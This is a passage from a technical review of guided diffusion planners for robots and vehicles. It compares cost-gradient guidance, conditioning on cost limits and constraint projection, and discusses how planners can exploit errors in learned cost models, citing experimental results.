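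Their remedy for off-the-shelf models is random augmentation. At each step, they apply ten random changes to the estimated clean image, such as shifting or resizing it, altering its colors or cutting out a patch, and average the ten gradients. A pattern that fools the classifier only at exact pixel positions should largely cancel out, while the shape of a bird should remain. When they repeated the test without a diffusion model, the images produced using ResNet-50 with augmentation began to show the target's color and shape. Augmentation added about 5% to the time per step.

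In full image generation, they combined augmentation with an adaptive step size and compared the result with FreeDoM, the training-free method they built on. For faces guided by 1,000 sketches, the mismatch with the sketch fell from 34.2 to 30.4 and FID from 52.2 to 41.3. For ImageNet images guided by text, the match between image and prompt rose from 25.9 to 27.7. They guided with one version of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, and evaluated with a larger version, so that images that exploited flaws in only the first would not get high scores. Because these comparisons change the augmentation and the step size together, they don't show how much augmentation contributed.

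Shen and colleagues' motion experiment is closer to planning. They guided a model of human movement toward a target location and around an obstacle. Their hand-written cost combined the squared distance from the target in the last frame with a penalty for entering the obstacle. Because no neural network computes this cost, they saw no obvious problem with adversarial gradients and left augmentation out. For jogging, the adaptive step size alone cut the target error from 35.0 with FreeDoM to 2.9, and the obstacle penalty from 7.8 to 1.2. This shows that gradient guidance can work well when the cost measures the real geometry, though it isn't evidence for augmentation.

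### Accurate classifiers with wrong gradients

An earlier study complicates the advice to train on noisy samples. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) guided an ImageNet model with a classifier trained on noisy images and got an FID of 8.27. An off-the-shelf ResNet applied to the one-step estimate did better, at 7.17. Smoother activation functions in the ResNet improved this to 6.61, and changes to the guidance direction and schedule brought it to 5.19. The classifier trained on noisy images was better calibrated only in the last 50 of 250 steps. FID measures realism and variety and can miss a fooled classifier, so the result doesn't refute Shen and colleagues. Both groups found that smoothing the guiding model helps, but they disagree about whether training on noise is the best way to smooth it.

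*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) shows why a classifier's smoothness matters separately from its accuracy. It proves that, under very general conditions, predicted probabilities can become arbitrarily accurate while their gradient stays wrong. The proof adds a fine ripple of height 1/n to the correct probabilities and makes it repeat n times as often. As n grows, the prediction error shrinks to zero, but the gradient error remains because the ripple's slope stays at about 1.

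In a 50-dimensional test, a finer ripple reduced the divergence between predicted and true probabilities from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.343. That is about as large as the square of the correct gradient at the center of the distribution, which is 0.36. With a taller ripple, the predictions still improved but the gradient error grew from about 4 to about 300.

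Sahu and colleagues also prove that if the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities and its divergence from them is ε², the squared gradient error is at most proportional to d · ε, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions. This guarantee weakens as plans get longer, and they caution that typical deep networks may not meet all of its conditions. The ripples in their negative result are artificial, so that result doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. It does show that high accuracy on test trajectories doesn't guarantee that a cost model will steer a planner in the right direction.

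*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found that the diffusion network can also distort the gradient. A network that predicts noise has to convert its prediction into a clean estimate, and this conversion divides by the small share of signal left in the sample. In the paper's notation, when a sample is 1% signal and 99% noise, the conversion multiplies any error by 99. A network that directly predicts the clean sample avoids this amplification. The pull toward the data manifold is also weakest at high noise, so guidance early in sampling can overpower it.

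Lee and Lee tested this on data that lay along two crossed lines in up to 512 dimensions, using networks that differed only in what they predicted. Under strong guidance in 512 dimensions, 93.3% of samples stayed near the lines when the network predicted clean data, compared with 21.5% when it predicted velocity (the difference between clean data and noise) and 0.5% when it predicted noise.

They also guided large image models toward 143 bird species and used a separate classifier to check the results. Under strong guidance, the classifier correctly identified 29.6% of the birds from a model that predicts noise and 26.0% from one that predicts clean images. But the noise-predicting model's birds repeated the same few poses against dark backgrounds, and its images were further from real photos of the species, with an FID of 36.7 compared with 30.6. The models differed in more than what they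 predicted, so the crossed lines are clearer evidence. Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers on training-free guidance and found that only two reported a measure that could detect such damage.

Botteghi and colleagues noticed no substantial difference between predicting noise and predicting clean trajectories for their simulated robot arm, though they don't report comparing the two under strong guidance.

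### Why long trajectories are exposed

Many small errors in a cost model can add up to a large one. Suppose a plan has 300 timesteps with two position coordinates each, or 600 coordinates in total. Under the prior, each coordinate varies independently around a typical route with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the cost model has a spurious slope of 0.02 in every coordinate, so moving any coordinate by 1 in a certain direction lowers the predicted cost by 0.02 without changing the true cost.

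For a Gaussian prior and a cost with constant slope g, tilting shifts each coordinate by λ · s² · g, where λ is the guidance scale and s is the standard deviation. With λ = 5, s = 1 and g = 0.02, the shift is 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be hard to notice. Across 600 coordinates, these shifts lower the predicted cost by 600 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.2. If the planner accepts plans with a predicted cost below 1, a dangerous plan passes when its predicted cost falls from 2 to 0.8.

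The reduction equals λ · s² · g² times the number of coordinates, so doubling the plan's length doubles the reduction. A single coordinate would need a slope of 0.49, about 25 times steeper, to produce the same reduction, and engineers would be more likely to find an error that large. Training on noisy samples wouldn't rule out the small slopes, because their combined slope of 0.49 is below Shen and colleagues' limit, which is about 1.6 for a cost of up to 2 when σ is 1.

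This calculation uses the exact tilted distribution, so a perfect sampler would exploit the error as well. So would a planner that generated many unsteered plans and kept the one with the lowest score, because the spurious slopes give about one plan in 140 a score at least 1.2 below average by chance. Gradients matter more at higher scales. At a scale of 20, the predicted cost falls by 4.8, or nearly ten standard deviations of its normal variation, and a planner could not practically generate enough unsteered plans to find one that low.

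A narrow prior can prevent nearly all of this exploitation. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1, the same guidance moves it by only 5 × 0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.00001, and the predicted cost falls by 0.00012. The exploitation is 10,000 times smaller because it scales with the prior's variance.

Real trajectories vary little in some directions and a lot in others. Recorded robots may take routes a meter apart, but they rarely zigzag from one timestep to the next. In general, the reduction is λ · gᵀΣg, where g is now the list of spurious slopes and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. Shen and colleagues derive a similar filter for training-free guidance. Passing the gradient through the diffusion network multiplies it by the covariance of the clean samples that could have produced the noisy sample, up to a factor that depends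 on the noise level.

In their motion experiments, one method removed this filter by taking the gradient with respect to the clean estimate, skipping the diffusion network. The target cost depends only on the last frame, so the gradient changed only that frame, and the method failed to steer people accurately to the target.

The prior therefore protects a planner when exploiting an error in the cost model would take movements that are rare in the recordings, such as zigzags. It gives little protection when ordinary movements are enough. For example, if a cost model underestimates the danger of driving close to a shelf, and recorded robots passed the shelf at many distances, guidance can move the whole route closer without making it look unusual.

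### Safety gradients in robot and driving planners

Planners apply these updates to both learned and hand-written costs. Botteghi and colleagues add the gradients of a safety classifier and a reward-predicting network, each with its own scale. For their simulated arm, they generated 64 plans at a time and selected one without collisions. With both guides, the arm stayed out of a forbidden circle in the runs they illustrate, but they give no collision rates, and the selection may partly explain the result. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) combines the gradients of a learned reward model and a learned dynamics model to keep plans physically consistent. This could prevent some ways of exploiting the reward model, but the dynamics model is also learned and has its own errors.

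Planners for robot arms often use hand-written collision costs. According to *Sum of Costs Diffusion with Dynamic Guidance for Motion Planning*, an early planner followed the gradient of a single cost, and its successor EDMP showed that one type of cost wasn't enough for varied scenes. EDMP used a different cost for each batch of plans, whereas the paper's planner follows the gradient of the sum of several costs.

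A hand-written cost can be correct everywhere and still give the planner little slope to follow. The obstacle penalty in Shen and colleagues' motion experiment is a smoothed step, 100 · sigmoid(−50 · (distance − radius)) for each frame. Its slope is 1,250 per unit of distance at the obstacle's edge, but only about 0.2 at 0.2 units to either side. Half a unit inside the edge, the slope is practically zero, so a point deep inside a large obstacle gets almost no push outward. Jeon and colleagues add that gradient guidance can't handle rules with no usable slope, such as a requirement to pass through a particular state.

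*PC-Diffuser* argues that hand-crafted driving rewards often lack meaningful gradients and can disrupt the behavior the planner has learned. Its experiments use nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic. In a set of scenarios where the unguided planner always collided, the planner still collided in 74% of cases when guided by a hand-crafted distance cost. Some of the improvement may not come from the cost, because the scenarios were selected for collisions and almost any change to the plan would avoid a few of them.

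If a gradient is correct but too weak to move an unsafe plan, the planner's check can still reject the plan. But where a learned cost model has a spurious slope, guidance lowers the predicted cost without making the plan safer, so the plan passes the check. The 74% figure doesn't show which happened, because *PC-Diffuser* reports collisions but not the predicted costs of the guided plans.

Guidance can also follow errors unrelated to adversarial patterns. *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner that adds up rewards only as far as the end of its plan. In the paper's example, this planner prefers a route with slightly more reward within the plan over one that leads to a reward of 10 just after the plan ends. With a safety cost limited in the same way, the planner would favor a plan that ends one step before a crash. Smoothing the cost model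 would not help, since its gradient is already correct for a cost that leaves out everything after the plan ends.

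## The case for conditioning on a cost limit

Some researchers leave the cost model out of sampling to avoid following its errors. They give the diffusion model a cost limit as an input, and it generates a trajectory to match, much as an image generator turns a caption into a picture.

### How classifier-free guidance works

Classifier-free guidance needs one network that can denoise with or without a label. For a safety planner, the label of a recorded trajectory could be a cost limit that the trajectory satisfies. During training, the network usually receives the label with the noisy trajectory, but the training program randomly replaces some labels with an empty label, written ∅. In tests on small ImageNet images, Ho and Salimans found that dropping the label 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, while 50% was consistently worse.

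To generate a plan, the planner runs the network twice at each denoising step, once with the requested limit l and once with the empty label. It then combines the two noise predictions:

ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε(xₙ, l) − w · ε(xₙ, ∅).

The conditioning weight w sets how far the planner exaggerates the difference the label makes. If the network predicts 0.5 with the label and 0.3 without it, the combined prediction is 0.5 at w = 0 and 0.9 at w = 2. Some papers report 1 + w instead of w, so the weights below are converted to w where necessary.

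No classifier gradient appears in this formula, so Ho and Salimans conclude that following it can't be a gradient-based attack on a classifier.

Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) applied the method to planning in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* Their planner, Decision Diffuser, generates only states, and a second network infers the action that leads from each state to the next. Returns (total rewards) are scaled from 0 to 1, and the user requests a good plan by setting the label to 1. Ajay and colleagues dropped the label 25% of the time and used weights between 0.2 and 0.8.

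The argument for conditioning is that it avoids a known weakness of learned value functions, which predict future reward. A value function trained on recorded data may give high values to actions absent from that data, and the error persists because the robot never tries those actions during training. The value function's gradient can then steer a planner toward them. Decision Diffuser learns from the recorded returns directly, so it has no value function whose errors could affect its plans. The same argument applies to cost, since a planner that never differentiates a cost model can't follow that model's errors.

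Decision Diffuser can also take constraints as labels. In a simulated block-stacking task, Ajay and colleagues trained it on 10,000 demonstrations, each satisfying a constraint such as "block A is above block B". The trained model satisfied the requested constraint in 58.0% of stacking trials and 62.7% of rearrangement trials, compared with 45.6% and 58.9% for Diffuser.

Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* They trained more than 6,000 diffusion models on simulated tasks and found that classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance earned comparable returns. They suggest that a fixed return target may limit classifier-free guidance, because the return still available changes during a task. A cost limit is easier to update, because the planner can subtract the cost it has already incurred. Lu and colleagues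 measured only returns, so their result doesn't show whether conditioning makes plans safer.

### TREBI's switch between reward and cost

The main gradient-guided rival is TREBI, which Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, built on Diffuser. At each denoising step, TREBI predicts the total cost of the noisy plan. If the prediction is within the remaining budget, TREBI follows the reward gradient alone. Otherwise it follows

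∇R − n · ∇C,

where R is the predicted reward, C is the predicted cost and n sets how strongly cost counts. After each action, TREBI subtracts the cost incurred from the budget.

The cost predictor therefore determines both when TREBI steers toward safety and in which direction. Raising n made plans safer at first, but at n = 10,000 both cost and reward got worse, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the guidance becoming less smooth. Still, in a ten-day trial on an advertising platform, 14.7% of TREBI's trajectories broke their constraint, compared with 18.7% to 22.9% for four other methods.

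Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of switching is fragile because cost classifiers correlate poorly with true cost on several tasks, so the planner may apply the cost gradient at the wrong time.

### Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion

Their alternative, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (May 2026), handles cost and reward differently. A trajectory either meets the cost limit or breaks it, so the limit gives the planner no smooth slope to follow. Reward is a matter of degree and does have a useful gradient. The planner therefore conditions on the limit and follows a gradient only for reward:

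guided score = (1 + w) · score(xₙ, l) − w · score(xₙ, ∅) + λ · ∇R(xₙ),

where R is a learned reward predictor and λ is the reward scale.

Chen and colleagues tested their planner on the 38 tasks of the DSRL benchmark, which involve simulated robots, cars and drones. They set a total cost limit of 10, the strict end of the benchmark's usual range of 10 to 80, and normalized costs so that 1 is the limit. Their planner met the limit on 36 tasks. By their count, TREBI met it on 15, and FISOR, the best of the other methods, met it on 27. The new planner had an average normalized cost of 0.70 and an average reward of 0.33, compared with 1.94 and 0.28 for TREBI.

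The simulated agents actually incurred these costs, so an error in a learned cost model can't have made the result look better than it was. The count of tasks somewhat exaggerates the gap, because TREBI exceeded the limit by 16% or less on five of the tasks it failed. Each figure is an average over 20 episodes and three random seeds, so single episodes may exceed the limit even on tasks that count as safe.

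A planner conditioned on a cost limit has no predicted cost to compare with the true cost. The limit is the closest equivalent, so one way to look for exploitation is to change the limit and check whether the true cost changes with it. On four tasks, a single trained model stayed within limits of 10, 20 and 30 and earned more reward as the limit rose. It also kept its cost below a limit that rose from 1 to 3 to 10 during an episode.

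The planner failed on PointCircle1, with a normalized cost of 2.74, and on DroneCircle, with 4.56. Safe behavior is possible on both tasks. On PointCircle1, TREBI, which uses gradient guidance on cost, incurred no cost and earned more reward than the planner (0.41 against 0.31). On DroneCircle, FISOR had a cost of 0.09 and a reward of 0.49, while the planner's reward was −0.09. Since the planner did badly on reward as well as safety on DroneCircle, it is unlikely to have failed there because it favored reward too much.

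Chen and colleagues also swapped the two roles, so that the planner conditioned on reward and followed a gradient for cost. The swapped version exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks they tried.

| Task | Cost, original | Cost, swapped | Reward, original | Reward, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.63 | 2.01 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| CarButton2 | 0.62 | 1.11 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| HopperVel | 0.34 | 1.92 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
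| CarRun | 0.03 | 3.84 | 0.97 | 2.18 |
| DroneRun | 0.58 | 9.38 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

This is good evidence that conditioning suits a cost limit better than a gradient does, but weaker evidence about why. The swap changed how the planner handled both reward and cost, and on four tasks the swapped version earned more reward, so conditioning on reward may have outweighed the cost gradient. HopperVel is harder to explain that way, because its reward fell while its cost rose. The comparison includes true costs but not predicted ones, so it can't show whether the planner exploited the cost predictor or the gradient was too weak or came too late.

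### How reward guidance can undo safety

Conditioning on the limit doesn't protect a plan from other influences. Chen and colleagues varied both scales in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Each cell shows normalized cost, with reward in parentheses.

| Conditioning weight | Reward scale 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 (0.39) | 0.39 (0.42) | 0.78 (0.49) | 1.84 (0.51) |
| 2 | 0.13 (0.40) | 0.36 (0.42) | 0.59 (0.44) | 0.87 (0.46) |
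| 4 | 0.11 (0.41) | 0.30 (0.43) | 0.41 (0.42) | 0.52 (0.45) |
| 8 | 0.11 (0.41) | 0.16 (0.43) | 0.18 (0.35) | 0.21 (0.31) |

At a conditioning weight of 1, raising the reward scale from 0.01 to 0.08 multiplied the cost by 13, taking it well past the limit. At a weight of 8, the cost stayed near 0.2. Chen and colleagues explain that high-return trajectories in recorded data often also have high costs. For example, if fast driving earns more reward but causes more collisions, the reward gradient makes the plan faster and less safe.

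At a weight of 1, the planner gave up safety for reward. This isn't exploitation, because the reward really did rise and no cost model gave a wrong score. But an engineer who assumes every plan meets the requested limit would accept dangerous plans.

In the bottom row, by contrast, the true reward fell from 0.43 to 0.31 as the reward scale rose from 0.02 to 0.08, even though the planner was following the reward gradient more strongly. That could mean the planner was exploiting errors in the reward predictor, or that two strong forces had distorted the plans. Predicted rewards would help to tell which.

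Chen and colleagues address this by changing what the reward predictor learns. Because replanning can't undo a cost in a plan's opening steps, they subtract a penalty from the reward target of every recorded trajectory with any cost in its first f steps. The penalty is large enough to give these trajectories lower targets than any trajectory with a safe start. If rewards range from 0 to 1 per step and a plan has 32 steps, a penalty slightly above 32 is enough.

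Without this relabeling, stronger reward guidance raised the reward but broke the cost limit. Plans made with relabeling stayed within the limit, and larger values of f made them more cautious. Chen and colleagues also show mathematically that relabeling reduces the extra cost from reward guidance if changes that add early costs also tend to raise the total cost. Their analysis is a first-order approximation, so it assumes guidance changes the plan only a little.

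Relabeling weakens the claim that the planner has no cost model to exploit. The gradient of the relabeled reward is the original reward gradient plus a term that points away from early costs, so the planner follows the gradient of a reward predictor that has learned something about safety. If the predictor misses a hazard that appears early in a plan, reward guidance can still steer the plan toward that hazard, and only the conditioning opposes it.

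### The classifier implied by the formula

Even without a reward predictor, classifier-free guidance contains a classifier of sorts. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a noisy plan will turn into one within the limit:

P(l | xₙ) = P(l) · p(xₙ | l) / p(xₙ).

The gradient of its logarithm is the conditional score minus the unconditional score, which is the difference that w multiplies. With perfect predictions, classifier-free guidance would therefore be the same as classifier guidance with a perfect classifier.

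Real predictions are imperfect, and Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two learned scores need not be the gradient of any classifier. They also cite earlier findings that classifiers derived from generative models usually perform worse than classifiers trained directly. Their formula therefore rules out an attack on a separate classifier, but the direction it follows can still be wrong.

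If the two noise predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the combined prediction has an error of about 0.16 at a weight of 0.5 and 1.2 at a weight of 8. If the two errors are identical, the combined error stays at 0.1. The same network makes both predictions, so their errors probably overlap, but they may not match. When the errors differ in a consistent direction, the difference acts like a false slope in a cost model, and the planner follows it at every step.

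This would exploit the diffusion model itself if it raised the implied probability of meeting the limit without lowering the true cost. Planners don't normally compute that probability for finished plans, so the exploitation would be hard to notice.

Conditioning does have an important theoretical advantage over a cost gradient. The distribution that classifier-free guidance aims at is

p(τ | l) · P(l | τ)ʷ.

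For a finished trajectory τ whose cost is fully determined, P(l | τ) is 1 if its recorded cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power doesn't change it, so every positive weight gives the same target, the prior restricted to trajectories whose recorded cost is within the limit.

Conditioning on a cost limit removes the exponential growth of scoring errors in ordinary cost guidance. With a hard limit of 10, a dangerous trajectory with a recorded cost of 0 has no advantage over a safe one with a recorded cost of 9. Stronger conditioning wouldn't make the dangerous trajectory more common relative to the safe one, provided the planner sampled the target distribution exactly.

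### Distortion at high weights

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) proves that guidance doesn't sample from its intended target distribution. The guidance weight doesn't change the target for finished trajectories, but it does change the target for noisy ones, which may still turn out safe or unsafe. At every step, a high weight pushes the plan away from regions where the outcome is uncertain. In the cases the paper analyzes, samples increasingly gather at the boundary of the set that satisfies the condition. If the score has any error, a large enough weight pushes samples outside that set.

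*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, which is partly a review of this theory, adds that two standard samplers produce different distributions from the same guidance, and neither matches the target distribution.

 
The 2026 paper also notes that networks distilled from guided samplers inherit the distortion.

How far this applies to planners is uncertain. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) points out that Chidambaram and colleagues studied one-dimensional data with two components. It finds that with more dimensions and components, samples gather at the edges only for "surface classes", which lie on the outside of the data. If so, strong conditioning could push a robot's route far from a single hazard but might not affect a safe corridor between two hazards. The size of the weight also matters. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion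 Models* (2025), which studies models of discrete data such as text, finds that samples depart from the target at every positive weight, but only slightly at a weight of 1.

Some distortion could make plans safer. A robot that always passes a shelf at the greatest distance in the recordings has a wide safety margin. With a still higher weight, the plan might keep away from the shelf by going through a wall. That would be a failure of realism, and it would count as exploitation only if the model scored the plan as safer while its true cost stayed high. The MetaDrive results show no such damage from conditioning alone. At the lowest reward scale, raising the weight from 1 to 8 cut the cost from 0.14 to 0.11 and left the reward about the same.

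Image generators often use high weights, which can visibly degrade the images. Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colors at a weight of 3. Pokle, Doucet and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules*, report that text-to-image systems typically use a constant weight of about 7.5, which can cause artifacts and oversaturation. They trained a small network to adjust the weight for each prompt, noise level and partly denoised image, and it outperformed constant weights.

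*Guidance Matters* (2026) shows that a separate scorer can rate images higher despite this damage. In its example, Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture of an astronaut on a horse at guidance weights of 4.5, 9, 14 and 19. The score from HPS v2, a model of human preferences, rose from 31.45 to 32.23, 32.57 and 32.60, even as the image began to deteriorate. The paper suggests that people like vivid colors, so preference models learn to give higher scores to the saturated images that strong guidance produces. It also compared eight newer guidance methods with ordinary classifier-free guidance at a matching weight, and much of their apparent advantage disappeared.

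In that example, HPS v2 only evaluated the finished images, and nobody used its gradient to generate them. A scorer's score can therefore rise as quality falls even when its gradient isn't used. This isn't exploitation of the guiding model, because HPS v2 didn't guide generation. The equivalent for a planner would be a false-safe trajectory, where strong conditioning could produce plans that a separate safety check wrongly passes.

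Choosing among finished plans can cause a similar problem. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ki, Oh and colleagues, 2025) generated unguided plans for a maze and kept the one that a learned critic rated highest. With 500 or 5,000 candidates, this tended to select unfamiliar plans with inflated ratings. A planner that conditions on a cost limit and then picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost would run the same risk.

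### Wrong labels and impossible requests

A conditional planner treats its cost labels as true. Suppose a faulty sensor records 1% of unsafe trajectories as safe, and the planner samples exactly from the trajectories labeled safe. If 10% of all recorded trajectories are truly safe, about 8% of the plans will be unsafe. If only 0.1% are truly safe, mislabeled trajectories outnumber the safe ones about ten to one, and about 91% of the plans will be unsafe.

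In the second case, every plan is labeled safe, but the share that is actually unsafe has fallen only from 99.9% to 91%. That meets the definition of exploitation, because the apparent danger disappears while most of the real danger remains. It happens without a gradient, and changing the conditioning weight wouldn't help. Engineers would need better labels or more safe recordings.

Accurate labels can also mislead when chance affects the outcome, because they record what happened on a trip rather than how risky the driving was. Imagine that half the recorded trips are by careful drivers, who never crash, and half are by reckless drivers, who crash on 10% of their trips. Conditioning on trips without a crash removes few of the reckless drivers' trips, which still make up 47% of the remaining data. A planner that copies this mix will crash on about 4.7% of trips, compared with 5% without conditioning.

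Decision Diffuser lost its advantage over Diffuser when Ajay and colleagues replaced a share of the robot's actions with random ones in a block-pushing task. With no random actions, Decision Diffuser succeeded 84.7% of the time and Diffuser 72.4%. With 15% random actions, the rates were 41.3% and 41.6%. Part of the decline reflects a harder task, but Ajay and colleagues also note that planners conditioned on return can't distinguish good actions from good luck.

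The user may also request something the data don't contain, such as a very low cost with a very high return. Ki and colleagues report that classifier-free guidance often produces unreliable plans when the condition differs from those in training. Decision Diffuser can combine familiar conditions to some extent. Ajay and colleagues trained it on routes that ended either inside a large circle or outside a smaller one with the same center. When given one condition, it met that condition every time, and when given both, it met both 91.3% of the time. When no trajectory could satisfy all the conditions, its behavior became incoherent.

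The way the planner receives the request also matters. Decision Diffuser combined two running gaits of a four-legged robot by adding the effects that each gait's label had on the noise prediction. When Ajay and colleagues instead added the labels themselves and gave the network the sum, which it had never seen in training, it failed to produce any gait.

These failures are extrapolation rather than exploitation unless a cost model or safety check passes the resulting plans. Lin and colleagues give a condition for when the data support a request. If the planner may depart from the prior by a KL divergence of at most ε, trajectories within the cost limit must make up at least e^−ε of the prior, or about 0.7% for ε = 5. The condition covers only the cost limit, so a dataset can satisfy it and still contain no trajectory that combines a low cost with the requested return.

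## The case for enforcing constraints during sampling

A planner that follows a cost gradient or conditions on a cost limit can still return an unsafe plan. Some researchers want planners to rule out such plans altogether by enforcing constraints on every sample. They argue that a planner can otherwise accept a penalty in exchange for a gain elsewhere.

A robot might score each route by its duration in seconds plus a penalty of 5 for every second in a forbidden zone, and choose the route with the lowest score. If a shortcut takes 40 seconds, 2 of them in the zone, and a safe detour takes 55, the robot takes the shortcut, which scores 50. Raising the penalty to 10 makes it take the detour, but if the detour took 65 seconds, it would still choose the shortcut. A constraint against entering the zone excludes the shortcut however long the detour is.

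Constraints also seem to remove the opportunity for exploitation. Engineers can write down a speed limit or the measured position of a wall, and the planner can check each trajectory against it by direct calculation, so there is no learned score with errors to exploit.

The simplest way to enforce a constraint is to generate unsteered plans and discard those that break it. Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig note in *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (2024) that this samples correctly from the prior restricted to allowed plans, but takes too long when allowed plans are rare. If one plan in 10,000 qualifies, the planner needs 10,000 attempts on average to find one. Most methods therefore repair plans instead of discarding them.

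### Projection after each denoising step

Projection repairs a sample by moving it to the nearest point in the allowed set A:

P(x) = the point y in A that minimizes ‖y − x‖².

If the obstacle is a disc with center c and radius r, a point x inside it moves straight outward to the edge:

P(x) = c + r · (x − c) / ‖x − c‖.

If the disc is centered at (0, 0) with a radius of 2, the point (0.6, 0.8) lies 1 unit from the center and moves to (1.2, 1.6). Points outside the disc stay where they are. The formula is undefined at the center because every point on the edge is equally near.

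Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, project the sample after every update:

x ← P(x + γ · score(x) + √(2γ) · z),

where γ is the step size and z is fresh noise. The planner repeats this update several times at each noise level. As the noise fades, ordinary denoising becomes a climb toward more probable samples, so denoising with projection becomes a search for the most probable sample in the allowed set.

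Their theory covers convex sets, which contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. They prove that, under some further conditions, projecting a sample leaves the next update at least as close to the allowed set, on average, as it would be without projection. The free space around an obstacle isn't convex, so there they rely on experiments. In one experiment, a model conditioned on the required positions of a moving object never converged to samples that met them, while projection reduced the violation to zero.

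Projection is closer to gradient guidance than it looks. Römer and colleagues consider a hand-written cost equal to the squared distance from the allowed set, divided by 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise at that step. If the set is convex, the gradient of this cost at the proposed mean μ is (μ − P(μ)) / σ². A guidance step multiplies the gradient by σ² and subtracts it, which gives

μ − (μ − P(μ)) = P(μ).

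One guidance step on this cost therefore moves the sample exactly to its projection. Adding noise afterwards could push the sample back out of the set, so their planner projects after adding the noise.

Projecting once, at the end of sampling, would be enough to make the plan meet its constraint. Earlier projections can only affect how plausible the plan is. Christopher and colleagues argue that these earlier projections are needed because a single late correction may move a sample far from the training data.

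But repeated projection can also produce implausible plans, because it moves to the nearest allowed point even if that point is improbable under the prior. Suppose a route crosses the disc just above its center, with consecutive positions at (−0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1). Projection moves them to about (−1.96, 0.39) and (1.96, 0.39). Both are on the edge of the obstacle, so the plan passes its check. But to follow it, the robot would have to travel 3.9 units in one timestep, straight through the obstacle.

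### Projection that includes the robot's dynamics

Römer and colleagues prevent such jumps by adding the robot's dynamics to the constraint. Their planner looks for the nearest trajectory in which every state and action is allowed and each state follows from the previous state and action according to a model of the robot.

Since that model is imperfect, they also keep planned states a margin m inside the allowed region. If the robot's real next state is always within m of the predicted one, the real state must be allowed too. The planner replans after every action, so the same argument applies at each timestep.

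They tested this on a simulated robot arm from the D3IL benchmark. The tip of the arm has to reach a line beyond six pillars, and the researchers added forbidden regions. The 96 training demonstrations had been made without regard to these regions. Their dynamics model added velocity times elapsed time to the current position. They set the margin to 0.025 after measuring the model's errors in 100 runs. The table shows how often the arm reached the line without breaking a constraint.

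| Method | Without margin | With margin |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no added constraints | 7% | not applicable |
| Gradient guidance | 9% | 13% |
| Projection at every step, without dynamics | 7% | 7% |
| Projection only at the end, with dynamics | 32% | 96% |
| Projection at every step, with dynamics | 49% | 98% |

Projection without dynamics did no better than ignoring the constraints, probably because it moved the planned positions but barely changed the actions, which the robot carries out. The margin also made a large difference. With the margin, projecting at every step added only two percentage points over projecting at the end, although the arm reached the line sooner, in 69 timesteps instead of 79.

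Even a crude model of the dynamics helped. The arm succeeded in 77% of runs when the planner assumed timesteps four times too long, and in 86% when it assumed timesteps four times too short.

According to the theory, the full method should never break a constraint, but about 2% of runs did, so at least one assumption must have failed in those runs. The margin was only an estimate. The allowed set also wasn't convex, so the solver may not always have found an allowed plan.

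For some robots, the dynamics constraints are harder to satisfy than the obstacle constraints. A hopping robot, for example, can reach only a small set of states from its current one. *DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu et al., 2025) handles such robots with a simulator instead of equations. Its basic method simulates the most extreme actions from the current state and treats every state between the outcomes as reachable. It projects the next planned state onto this set, then repeats the process from the projected state.

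Small changes early in the plan affect everything that follows. In one example, the projected path of a hopping robot drifted far from the original plan, even though there was a feasible path close to it. A more successful version starts from the diffusion model's predicted actions, corrects each one with a small neural network and runs it through the simulator.

Bouvier and colleagues also compared different times to start projecting. The hopping robot's survival rate was 27% when they projected at every denoising step, 65% when they phased projection in as the noise fell, and 63% when they projected only at the end. In a slalom for a simulated quadcopter, the shares of plans that passed the obstacles were 0%, 81% and 79%, respectively. Early in denoising, the sample is almost all noise, and forcing it to obey the dynamics gives the diffusion model a poor starting point.

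Projecting from the start did far less harm in the arm experiment, where plans covered only 8 timesteps and the planner constantly replaced them. *DDAT* instead generates a long plan all at once, which gives early distortions more time to build up.

*DDAT* also worked on a real four-legged robot. The robot had to walk three meters along a one-meter-wide corridor without replanning, and it succeeded in 23 of 30 trials with *DDAT*, compared with 10 of 30 with an ordinary diffusion planner.

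### Barrier functions in SafeDiffuser

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) corrects samples gradually instead of moving them straight into the allowed set. It limits how a plan changes during denoising with barrier functions, which control engineers normally use to limit how a robot moves.

For the disc, a suitable barrier function is b(x) = ‖x − c‖² − r², which is negative inside the obstacle and positive outside. At each denoising step, the diffusion model proposes a change to every planned state. The planner then finds the change u closest to the proposal that satisfies

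∇b(x) · u + k · b(x) ≥ 0,

where k is a positive constant. Inside the obstacle, this condition forces b to rise. Outside, it lets b fall, but more slowly as the state nears the edge. Finding the closest such u is a quadratic program, a kind of optimization that computers solve quickly.

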